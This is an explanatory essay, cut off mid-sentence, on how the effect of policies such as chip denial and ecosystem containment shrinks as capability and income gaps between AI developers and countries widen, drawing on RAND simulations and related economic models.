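# How policy leverage decays as capability gaps between AI developers widen

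## What are policy leverage and a capability gap?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments may intervene to hold back a rival country, to prevent any single actor from becoming dominant, or to slow their own companies down while they make their systems safe. Policy leverage is how much an intervention made at a given moment changes the later course of the competition. According to one line of argument, leverage shrinks as the developer or country that is ahead (the leader) pulls away from the one behind it (the follower), so a policy that would have worked early does little if it comes late.

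Suppose the follower is a country that refines a metal the leader's chip factories need, and it halts exports for a year. The shortage sets the leader back three months, and the two sides otherwise progress at the same speed. If the leader was two months ahead when the embargo began, the follower ends the year one month ahead. If the leader was two years ahead, it is still 21 months ahead at the end of the year. The same delay matters far more when the gap is small.

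A longer lead might also reduce the damage itself. A leader two years ahead may have the money to buy the metal elsewhere and AI systems good enough to design around the shortage, so that the embargo delays it by three weeks instead of three months. This claim is stronger than the previous one and needs its own evidence. For some policies, a long lead helps. If the leader's own government wants a three-month pause for safety testing, a company two years ahead can pause and stay in front, while a company two months ahead would lose its place.

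We can put the definition more exactly. Leverage is the change in a chosen outcome, by a chosen deadline, per unit of policy effort:

leverage = (outcome with the policy − outcome without it) ÷ effort

How much leverage a policy has depends on which outcome is measured. The twelve-month embargo sets the leader back three months, or a quarter of a month for each month of effort, whether the gap is two months or two years. But it determines who leads at the end of the year only if the gap is two months, and has no effect on that outcome if the gap is two years.

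Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a simulation study from the American research organisation RAND, separates two outcomes: whether the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and, if it still does, how many years a policy delays it. The choice of deadline can change how a policy is judged. A policy that pushes the hundredfold mark from year 18 to year 21 succeeds completely under a 20-year deadline but fails under a 25-year one, despite the three-year delay. Neither outcome measures accidents. Sytsma's model assumes that developers can deploy their systems reliably, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control, so a safety rule that prevented a disaster would appear in it only as a change in someone's growth rate.

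### Ways to state a gap

A capability gap is how far the leader's AI systems are ahead of the follower's. The simplest measure is a difference in test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The meaning of a point depends on how the scale was built. On the scale used by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a difference in scores represents a ratio of odds. Every additional 200 points triples the odds that a model will solve a given task, so a 400-point lead means nine times the odds.

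Ratios suit quantities that have a true zero, such as income or computing power. Economists often use the natural logarithm of the ratio, or "log gap". A log gap of zero means parity, 0.5 means that the leader has about 1.65 times as much as the follower, 1.6 means about five times as much, and 2 means a little over seven times as much. The log gap makes changes easy to track. If the leader's income grows by 8 percent a year and the follower's by 5 percent, the log gap rises by about 0.03 every year, however wide it already is.

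Percentage gaps in test scores need more caution. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the annual AI Index, gives March 2026 ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between competing models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424. That lead is about 5 percent, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut it to about 3 percent without changing any prediction about how people vote. Under the chess formula used for such ratings, a 79-point lead means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about six times in ten. Gaps reported in different units can easily give opposite impressions of the same rivalry. In Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the American lead over China is 2.7 percent and has "effectively closed", whereas CAISI, testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro model a month later, put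 it about eight months behind.

The most intuitive way to measure a capability gap is in months, as either lag or catch-up time. Lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, so it depends on how fast the leader has been improving. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving, which depends on how fast the follower can improve.

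The difference matters because a lag can change while the score gap stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best models on its index improved by 6 points a year until reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterward. A follower that always trails by 7 points would be 14 months behind at the slower pace and six months behind at the faster one. Its catch-up time depends on how fast the follower itself improves. It would need two years to gain those 7 points at 3.5 points a year, and six months at 14 points a year.

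The gap between what the two sides' systems can do when one is "two months ahead", as in the opening example, therefore depends on how fast AI is progressing. At the recent pace, two months of progress come to a little over 2 points. If AI research ran ten times faster, two months would come to about 23 points, which is more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Even on a single scale, the length of a lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones over the first five months of 2026. The average difference was 8 points. The lag was four months if an open model counted as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better, and six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher. Two sources whose lags differ by a couple of months may therefore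 agree about the models but use different tests.

### Which gap?

The gaps between firms, between countries, and between what a firm has and what it sells can differ in size at the same time. In the Arena ratings for March 2026, four American companies were within 25 points of one another, so none had much of a lead. The gap between countries was larger and steadier. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A country can therefore have a comfortable lead while none of its companies does. When a government asks one of those companies to pause, the relevant gap is the narrow one between firms.

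Nearly all published estimates of the capability gap compare released models. Epoch AI notes that its estimates may understate the true gap because the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their best systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company has an unreleased model six months ahead of the one it sells, and a follower is seven months behind the released model, the follower is 13 months behind the system that the company's own researchers use. Withholding a model also prevents followers from imitating it by training on its outputs.

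Capability is only one of the things in which a country can lead. Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Kliment of GZERO Media that the United States is winning the race to build the most capable models, while China is winning the race to have its models used around the world. Sytsma's study treats the quality of each side's AI, how widely its economy uses AI, and how much computing hardware it owns as separate factors, and examines how they affect income. The study focuses on the gap in income between the two sides. Estimating that gap from a lead of some months on a test requires further assumptions about how quickly better AI makes a country richer.

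### Whose leverage?

The metal embargo was a case of a follower acting on a leader. A follower's levers are whatever the leader needs and the follower can withhold, such as materials, components, computing hardware or access to markets. The best-known such lever is the chip export control, a ban or limit on selling advanced processors abroad, but in 2026 the leading country is its main user. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) describes Chinese developers under pressure from export controls and from a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. The crackdown uses limits on access to models as its lever. These controls are meant to preserve a lead, so their record is only indirect evidence of what a follower could do to shrink one. A follower has less to withhold and faces an opponent with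 more money and better AI.

Rivals may also try to bind each other by agreement. RAND has described the choice facing the United States and China as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each side fears that restraint will give the other a decisive edge, so both race even if both would prefer that neither did. The main lever here is verification, meaning inspections, chip counts and other checks that the other side is keeping its word. Leverage is how much the agreement changes what both sides do. The size of the gap affects what each side would gain by cheating or refusing to sign. A follower two months behind could take the lead with a short violation, and a leader two years ahead may wonder what it gets in return for stopping.

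A government also has leverage over its own leading firms through domestic safety rules, such as tests before release, duties to report incidents, security standards and perhaps a compulsory pause. No foreign rival has to consent, and the government can in principle see the unreleased models. But a firm far ahead of its competitors may be hard to govern. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, warned that a drift towards monopoly in AI may erode the government's power to protect national security if one provider becomes too big to fail. It added that when there are many providers, access to powerful AI is harder to control and common safety practices are harder to agree on. A wider lead could plausibly strengthen or weaken this kind of leverage.

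### Growing and shrinking leads

A single measurement of a gap does not show whether it is growing, because a large lead may be shrinking and a small one may be about to grow quickly. Convergence means that leads shrink over time, and divergence means that they grow. Economists call a lasting pattern of either kind a regime, and a change from one to the other is a regime shift.

The regime depends largely on feedback, the process by which being ahead changes how fast the lead grows or shrinks. Some feedback widens a lead. Better AI can help build still better AI, and income from current systems can pay for new data centres. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge and methods from leader to follower through publication, imitation, hiring or theft, works against this. Copying usually costs less than inventing, so a follower with much to copy can move quickly. Britain's lead in machinery and America's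 in semiconductors both wore away, as Sytsma recalls in a short essay with the same title as the RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage*. DeepSeek seemed to repeat the pattern in January 2025, when its R1 model appeared to match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost and despite export controls. Sytsma argues that such efficiency gains can close a gap in capability but still leave the gaps in use and infrastructure open.

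The claim that joins these ideas appears explicitly in Sytsma's February 2026 RAND report: "The leverage of strategic intervention decays as economic asymmetries widen." It concerns what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, in which an early lead compounds and the follower cannot restore the balance in the time that matters. The interventions are policies that the follower uses against the leader. Sytsma presents the finding as a property of a simulated competition, and does not forecast when such advanced AI will arrive or recommend that any country act on the finding. The simulation does not cover agreements between rivals or domestic safety rules, so extending the claim to them requires a separate argument.

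Delay can also weaken a policy when no lead has widened. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study about keeping dangerous capabilities out of untrustworthy hands, attributes this to falling cost. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, better algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Export controls or rules on renting computing power hold them off only for a limited time. In this case, the controls fail because followers are catching up. An export control that does less in its third year than in its first therefore doesn't prove that leverage decays as the gap widens, since the gap may have been closing during that time.

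## When does a lead grow, and when does it shrink?

A lead grows when the feedback widening it is stronger than the diffusion narrowing it. Sytsma's model describes both with three equations simple enough to work through by hand. The equations cover two economic blocs at a stage when AI can do any job a person can. Every gap in them is a log gap, so a gap of 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much as the follower.

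### Three linked gaps

The technology gap, X, is how much more productive the leader's AI and other methods are. The deployment gap, Z, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, H, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, in chips, data centres and electricity. If investment moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, and costs the same in both blocs, the income gap, Y, is X + Z.

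The technology gap changes each year at the rate

dX/dt = λx·X + β·Z

The coefficient λx, technology's self-feedback, measures how a technology gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else acted on it. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it. β measures learning from deployment. A bloc that uses AI more widely gets more data and experience to improve it with.

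The deployment gap follows

dZ/dt = ρ·X + λz·Z

Better and more reliable systems find more uses, and ρ measures how strongly quality drives deployment. The self-feedback λz is negative in all of Sytsma's simulations. A deployment lead fades as the leader's market fills up and the follower copies the leader's uses of AI.

For hardware, the equation is

dH/dt = μ·Y + λh·H

The coefficient μ is the share of an income lead that turns into faster hardware growth, as a richer bloc builds more data centres. A negative λh means a hardware lead shrinks as the follower builds its own plants and finds other suppliers.

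Hardware holds the leader back only when Z exceeds H, meaning that its lead in deployment would be larger than its lead in capacity. A brake then reduces the deployment gap towards the hardware gap. The leader also learns and earns only from the systems it actually runs, so H replaces Z in the technology equation and in the income gap.

The full equations include a head start, which widens all three gaps for between three months and two years and then fades. It determines how big the lead is at that point, but not whether feedback then makes the lead grow. Once the head start has faded, doubling every gap doubles every rate of change, so the model has no critical size beyond which a lead becomes permanent. If policies lose force in this model as the lead widens, the reason therefore cannot be that large leads follow different rules from small ones.

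### Three routes to divergence

When hardware is ample, technology and deployment feed each other. Suppose that something holds the deployment gap at 1. The technology gap then settles at the level where learning just offsets copying, which is β divided by the size of λx. A technology gap of that size can in turn support a deployment gap ρ/|λz| times as large. After one trip around the loop, the original deployment gap of 1 has become

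βρ ÷ (λx·λz)

A lead grows when βρ > λx·λz and shrinks toward zero when βρ < λx·λz. Sytsma calls this self-reinforcing growth the deployment flywheel. It can widen a lead even while the follower steadily copies the leader's technology and its uses.

An intelligence explosion does not need such a loop. If λx is positive, a technology gap widens by itself, even when β and ρ are zero. Sytsma's system is stable when λx + λz is negative and λx·λz − βρ is positive, with both conditions required. As long as λz is negative, a positive λx always violates the second condition because it makes λx·λz negative. Most of the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's simulations include this self-reinforcing feedback.

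The remaining route opens when hardware is scarce. Income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the technology, and better technology raises income. The lead grows by this route if

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

Reinvestment appears on both sides of the condition, because a higher μ strengthens the loop and also slows the decay of the hardware lead. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader. It slows both blocs, but the richer one can build enough capacity to end its shortage sooner. Sytsma found that flywheels usually become limited by chips in this way, because a fast-growing lead in deployment soon needs more hardware than is available.

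Slow investment delays these effects but does not prevent them or change the thresholds for growth. If the technology and deployment gaps add up to 1 and capital makes up 30 percent of the economy's inputs, the leader is at first about twice as rich as the follower. It becomes 2.7 times as rich only after factories and equipment have caught up with the new technology.

### A "stable gap" that is not quite stable

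Sytsma's illustrative "stable gap" case shows how much depends on hardware. All three λ coefficients are −0.15, so each gap would halve in under five years in isolation. The other values are β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05.

With ample hardware, the lead grows. βρ is 0.08 and λx·λz is 0.0225, so each trip around the flywheel multiplies the lead by about 3.6. Once the lead settles into its long-run pattern, the log gap doubles about every five years. A leader with 1.65 times the follower's income would have 2.7 times the follower's income after five years and more than seven times after ten.

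When hardware is the binding constraint, βμ is 0.010 and λx·(λh + μ) is 0.015. The loop now returns only two-thirds of what goes into it, so the lead shrinks, but the log gap takes about 32 years to halve. A fivefold lead would still be nearly threefold after 20 years, which is why the case looks stable over the period Sytsma simulates.

The model itself determines which of the two conditions applies. While hardware is ample, the deployment gap grows to about three times the size of the hardware gap, so a hardware shortage soon begins and stops the lead from growing. This stability depends on the shortage. If the leader found a way to run the same AI on far fewer chips, the flywheel could start again even if the follower kept copying at the same speed. An embargo like the one on metal in the opening example could therefore help keep the flywheel stopped, as well as delay the leader by a few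 months.

The same tests apply to Sytsma's other cases. The last column gives the long-run pace implied by the coefficients when investment adjusts quickly.

| Case | Ample hardware: βρ against λx·λz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx·(λh + μ) | Log gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (little to gain from being ahead) | 0.005 < 0.0625, shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06, shrinks | halves every 3 years |
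| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, grows | 0.010 < 0.015, shrinks | halves every 32 years |
| Deployment flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, grows | 0.09 > 0.02, grows | doubles every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01, grows | 0.015 > 0.005, grows | doubles every 5 years |

The flywheel case widens the gap about as fast as the intelligence explosion, even though its λx is −0.2, which on its own would halve a technology lead in three and a half years. But that result depends on β and ρ both being 0.9, and nobody has measured either for AI this advanced.

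### Blocs and companies

All of this is about the incomes of economic blocs. Sytsma says the model also applies to individual countries, but does not extend it to companies. Using it to predict whether Anthropic will pull away from OpenAI or DeepSeek is an inference, and some of the coefficients would probably be quite different for companies.

In the model, a poorer bloc builds less hardware because it has less income. A company that is behind can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, and can rent computing power it could never afford to build, which weakens the reinvestment loop. Diffusion is probably also faster between companies, at least within one country, where researchers can change laboratories without relocating. A lead between countries could therefore grow while leads between companies within each country shrink. In the essay that accompanies the study, Sytsma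 adds that the model has no third parties or alliances, so a follower cannot borrow technology or money from allies.

### The case for convergence

AI knowledge leaks easily between developers, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to study DeepSeek's methods. Some copying is covert. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns in which three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

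A follower can learn a lot even when the leader publishes nothing. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it disclosed little about how the model worked. But the release showed that the approach worked at scale, so competitors knew where to put their effort, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too.

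They acknowledge that some leads last. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, have stayed ahead for decades because these technologies depend on factories, huge investments and unwritten know-how. AI's methods spread easily, which supports a strongly negative λx, but the data centres that run AI do not. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final bottlenecks, and think this may favour America's competitors. In Sytsma's model, however, a hardware bottleneck can just as well entrench the leader. It helps the follower only if the follower can build faster relative to its income, or if the leader gains little from what it builds.

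They also doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, would produce a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish. This objection applies to the intelligence explosion but not to the flywheel or the reinvestment loop.

#### How much does diffusion close?

A follower can copy more from the leader each month and still fall further behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how two rivals might restrain AI development. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or copying from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. If that fraction is a tenth and the leader's own research gains one point a month more than the follower's, the gap settles at 10 points, where the follower copies one point a month and so offsets the leader's advantage in research. If AI then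 speeds up the leader's research until that advantage is 10 points a month, the gap settles at 100 points, where the follower copies 10 points a month.

Catch-up may also get stronger as the gap widens. In Sytsma's basic equations, the follower closes the same proportion of the gap each year, whatever its size. But a follower that is far behind has more to copy, and the leader's older methods may be easier to copy than its latest ones. Sytsma notes that if catch-up did strengthen with the gap, fewer combinations of assumptions would lead to divergence, and a gap that would otherwise grow forever would instead converge to "a very large, but finite, gap".

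The size of the catch-up effect matters most. Suppose the log gap grows by 12 percent a year near parity, and each additional unit of log gap reduces that growth by three percentage points. The lead would stop growing at a log gap of 4, when the leader has about 55 times the follower's income. That is below RAND's hundredfold mark, but the follower would still be far behind. Catch-up could also weaken as the gap widens if the follower no longer had the hardware or skilled people to use what it copied.

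#### What would make the gap vanish?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which gaps between developers shrink to zero. In its model, developers divide their spending among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and each tries to win as many head-to-head comparisons as it can for the money it spends.

Gaps between developers disappear if two conditions both hold. Returns must diminish until more spending adds almost nothing, and developers must direct their improvements at their weaknesses, so that improvement across all developers and capabilities, weighted towards the largest gaps, is at least a fixed fraction of the gaps that remain. Neither condition is enough on its own. In the diffusion example, the follower closed a tenth of the gap every month but never caught up, because the leader kept advancing. The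 gap disappears only if the leader's steps also become smaller and smaller.

Raman and colleagues also show what could produce such catch-up. Users must care about every capability, the cost of extra spending must not rise too steeply, and a developer that is behind must still be able to improve, and more able the further behind it is. They say this last assumption becomes restrictive when a developer is far behind and further spending brings very small returns. A laboratory that knows how to improve but cannot get the chips might be in that position.

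Raman and colleagues then looked at Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Among the 12 developers with enough releases to compare, each additional 10 points of gap in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12. This is good evidence that developers work on their weak spots, but weaker evidence that the laggards will catch up overall, because the calculation adjusts for each developer's usual rate of improvement in each category, and a developer that is usually slow can stay behind. Over roughly the same period, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53 percent, though Raman and colleagues do not claim that competition on the leaderboard caused this.

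### When AI speeds up AI research

Diminishing returns are central to the case for convergence, but AI that does AI research might overcome them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback would have to be. It measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes further improvements arrive more than 1 percent faster, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held constant.

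The same threshold determines whether a lead compounds. Suppose two laboratories have equal staff and computing power and never copy each other, but one is 10 percent more efficient. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency speeds up improvement by only 0.8 percent, the leader makes about 8 percent more progress a year from a level 10 percent higher. Its proportional growth is slower than the follower's, so the lead shrinks even without copying. If the figure were 1.2 percent, the lead would grow. Any diffusion between the two would raise the threshold for the lead to grow.

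Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. On these figures, research feedback alone did not make leads compound as of September 2026. But the 9 percent figure rests on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they think the effect has been rising. A leader with more computing power can also pull away without this feedback.

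Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold and applies it to several laboratories at once. For a single laboratory the test is

R = χ·a ÷ σ

where a is how much better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation of systems to the next if R is above 1, and fade if it is below. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ at 2, so R is 0.75. As AI takes on more of the research, χ rises and R climbs slightly above 1. Then progress gets harder and R falls again. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress in this basic version but leaves R unchanged.

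When there are several laboratories, whether a lead grows depends on how much each gains from its own improvements and how much leaks to the others. Suppose that two similar laboratories each get back 0.8 of their own improvements through further research and 0.3 of the other's. An advance that both make returns as 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both accelerate. But a lead of 1 returns as 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it shrinks. If they shared less, and the figures were 1.2 and 0.1, the lead would return as 1.1 and grow. The lead between two such laboratories grows when the gain within each exceeds the transfer between them by more than 1. Sytsma's λx combines these effects into one constant, whereas in Burtsev's model a lead may compound for a while and then stop compounding when research gets harder.

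Burtsev's larger scenarios show the same contrast. The gaps between closed laboratories, which have strong internal feedback and exchange little, slowly widen. In an open system, no laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but together they do. The open laboratories go from broadly human-level AI to far more capable systems in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed ones, even though Burtsev gives them a fifth less research effort. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that more diffusion can help a follower stay in contention while making it harder for a government to get everyone to slow down.

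### Do followers give up or try harder?

Sytsma's equations treat a follower's effort as an automatic response to the gap, but a real follower decides whether to keep going. Economists have studied that decision since the 1980s in models of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery first. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. If so, the follower's discouragement alone will tend to widen a lead, even when both sides are equally good at research.

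Whether a follower gives up depends largely on whether it can leapfrog the leader. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead, and in some conditions even a tiny head start is enough to make it do so. If the follower has a real chance of jumping ahead, it competes vigorously. Changes of method in AI may create such chances. Arbel and Tokson argue that the American lead depended heavily on computing power before o1, and that reasoning models shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate.

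*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries with two firms, in which the one behind has to draw level before it can take the lead. Firms spend most on research when they are level, since each wants to escape the competition. A little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because it brings more firms level. With too much imitation, growth falls towards zero, because firms gain little from inventing something that a rival will have at once. Diffusion therefore changes how much effort both firms put into research, as well as the gap between them. However, the model makes large gaps easy to close, because a firm that is many steps behind needs only one successful innovation to draw level.

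Laboratory experiments give more support to the idea that close rivals try hardest than to the idea that followers give up. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experimental test of the Harris and Vickers model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and that the race did not move closer to monopoly as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players made the most effort on average when they were tied.

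A patent race also ends when somebody wins the prize, whereas a company with the second-best AI model can still sell it, so followers have a reason to keep competing. Even so, a company that falls far enough behind may run out of investors. A government that sees AI as a matter of national security may keep funding a programme that no investor would, so discouragement probably explains rivalry between companies better than rivalry between the United States and China.

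## How much effect does an intervention lose as the lead grows?

Sytsma used simulations to test how much a follower could still achieve once the leader was well ahead. The test covered only the simulated competitions that produced a hundredfold income lead within 20 years, an outcome the study labels DEA-100. Sytsma restarted each one from the moment the leader first had five times the follower's income, when the follower is clearly behind but may still have room to act. Each restart was run once with nothing changed and once with a policy in force until year 20. Comparing the two runs shows whether the policy prevented the hundredfold lead or, if not, how long the policy delayed it.

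### Denial and containment

Sytsma tested two policies. "Full-stack denial" targets the leader's technology and hardware together, which in practice would mean tight controls on advanced chips and restrictions on supply chains and data centre construction. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries while leaving its laboratories alone. It uses shared technical standards, certification rules, limits on government purchases and restricted access to platforms.

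In the simulation, each policy is a set of changes to the coefficients that govern the three gaps. The table gives the medium version of each policy, with the strong version in brackets. The changes in the weak version are half as large as those in the medium version.

| Coefficient | Denial | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| β, learning from deployment | −20% (−30%) | −10% (−15%) |
| λx, technology's self-feedback | −0.04 (−0.06) | no change |
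| μ, income turned into hardware growth | −20% (−30%) | no change |
| λh, hardware's self-feedback | −0.02 (−0.03) | no change |
| τ, the brake when hardware is scarce | +40% (+60%) | no change |
| ρ, quality driving deployment | no change | −20% (−30%) |
| λz, deployment's self-feedback | no change | −0.02 (−0.03) |

Sytsma assumes the sizes of these changes rather than deriving them from the record of any real export control, and describes the two policies as stand-ins for packages of measures. Either policy would also have drawbacks for a real follower. In the simulation there are none, the leader does not retaliate, and the coefficients change by the same amounts however far ahead the leader is.

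### What the policies achieved

The results depend mainly on whether the simulated competition includes an intelligence explosion (a positive λx).

| Policy | Explosion: kept below 100 times | Explosion: average delay | No explosion: kept below 100 times | No explosion: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
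| Strong denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Once the leader is five times richer, strong denial usually works without an intelligence explosion and usually fails with one. Containment does little in either case. The figures for competitions without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, compared with more than 1,900 for those with one.

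The average delays understate the policy's effect because they cover only the runs in which the leader still reached the hundredfold mark by year 20, which leaves out the runs in which the policy worked best. For strong denial without an explosion, the average of 6.9 years comes from about six runs.

The interventions differed in how far below 100 times they kept the final gap. Without an explosion, strong denial kept it below 50 times in 85.5 percent of runs, so most of its successes had a wide margin. Medium containment kept the gap below 100 times in 14.5 percent of runs but below 50 times in only 1.2 percent. Nearly all of its successes were therefore leads of between 50 and 100 times, and many of those leaders may have passed 100 times soon after year 20.

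The 20-year deadline also exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of competition. In Sytsma's essay on the study, the median time to a hundredfold lead is about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. To push the median case past the deadline, a policy would have to delay the lead by about ten years with an explosion, but by only five and a half without one. A policy that delayed both equally would therefore appear to prevent more of the slower leads.

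### Why denial fails against an explosion

Sytsma drew λx from a range that goes up to 0.5, and strong denial lowers it by 0.06. If λx starts at 0.3, the policy brings it down to 0.24, and the technology gap still feeds its own growth. The policy can make λx negative only if it starts below 0.06.

Without an explosion, a lead has to grow through a reinvestment loop with several steps, and denial weakens more than one of them. When hardware is scarce, the loop's strength depends on β times μ. Strong denial cuts each by 30 percent, which roughly halves their product. It also makes technology and hardware leads fade faster.

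Sytsma's two growing cases, the deployment flywheel and the intelligence explosion, show how much difference this makes. The table gives their long-run growth rates, calculated as before.

| Policy | Deployment flywheel: growth of log gap per year | Intelligence explosion: growth of log gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Strong containment | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| Weak denial | 10.5% | 12.1% |
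| Medium denial | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Strong denial | 0.6% | 7.9% |

Strong denial almost stops the flywheel but leaves the explosion with more than half its speed. This explosion is mild, with a λx of only 0.1. The same policy would remove a smaller share of the growth in a stronger explosion.

The flywheel column also shows why containment does so little. Two of its three changes, to ρ and λz, reduce how much AI the leader would like to deploy. But a hardware shortage already limits deployment, so only the small cut in β has any effect. Nearly all the runs without an explosion reached the hundredfold mark with deployment limited by hardware.

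Hardware measures can fail for the opposite reason. In the explosion case, the leader has more hardware than it needs to deploy its AI, so three of denial's five changes don't affect how fast the lead grows. A follower therefore needs to know which input limits the leader as well as the size of the lead.

### Does timing matter more than strength?

Sytsma also varied the trigger point, the size of the income gap at which the policy begins. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about 25 percent of hundredfold leads if it began early, but this share fell quickly as the trigger rose, to 11.5 percent at a fivefold gap (see the table of results). Without an explosion, weak and medium denial also prevented fewer hundredfold leads the later they began, but strong denial's success rate hardly changed across the earlier trigger points.

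Sytsma concludes from these results that "timing dominates intensity", meaning that a weak policy adopted early does more than a strong one adopted late. The essay's example is a policy that works when the leader has twice the follower's income but may fail when the leader has five or ten times as much.

In the published results, delay clearly reduces a policy's effect when the policy can only slow the lead's growth, but much less when it can stop that growth altogether. In competitions with an explosion, starting strong denial early instead of at a fivefold lead roughly doubles the share of hundredfold leads it prevents. Replacing weak denial with strong denial at a fivefold lead raises that share almost fourfold. Without an explosion, timing barely matters for strong denial over the earlier triggers, whereas at a fivefold lead weak denial prevents 30 percent of hundredfold leads and strong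 denial prevents 93 percent.

### The distance to the threshold runs out

A single equation, much simpler than Sytsma's model and not taken from the study, shows why delay is costly. Suppose that the log gap g grows at a constant rate λ, so that

dg/dt = λ·g

and that a policy lowers the growth rate by δ, to λ − δ. The leader reaches the hundredfold mark when g equals ln 100, or about 4.6. If the policy begins when the log gap is g, it delays that moment by

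delay = ln(4.6 ÷ g) × (1/(λ − δ) − 1/λ)

Take λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.06, the amount by which strong denial lowers λx.

| Leader's income when the policy begins | Years to the hundredfold mark without the policy | Delay from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the follower's | 7.6 | 2.4 years |
| 5 times | 4.2 | 1.3 years |
| 20 times | 1.7 | 0.5 years |

The policy has the same effect on the growth rate in every row and lengthens the remaining time by 32 percent. The delay shrinks because less time remains.

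Sytsma suggests that early action works better partly because the feedback has not yet reached full strength. But the model applies the same rules to large and small leads, so policy can lose leverage in the simulations largely because the leader is already closer to the hundredfold mark, even if the policy acts on the leader just as strongly.

The equation also shows that acting early can make up for a somewhat weaker policy, but not for one that is three times weaker, unless the follower acts almost at once. Medium denial, with δ = 0.04, delays the hundredfold mark by 1.4 years if it begins when the leader has twice the follower's income, which is slightly better than strong denial beginning at five times. Weak denial beginning at twice the follower's income delays the mark by only 0.7 years, and beats strong denial only if the strong policy waits until the leader is more than about 15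 times richer. To match strong denial at five times, weak denial would have to begin when the leader was just 11 percent ahead.

Waiting costs the follower the same amount of delay each year. With these numbers, every year of waiting takes nearly four months off the delay that the policy will eventually produce. The cost rises much more steeply if the follower has a deadline to meet. Suppose that the leader will reach the hundredfold mark in year 15 and the follower wants to hold it off until year 20. The policy then has to lower the growth rate by

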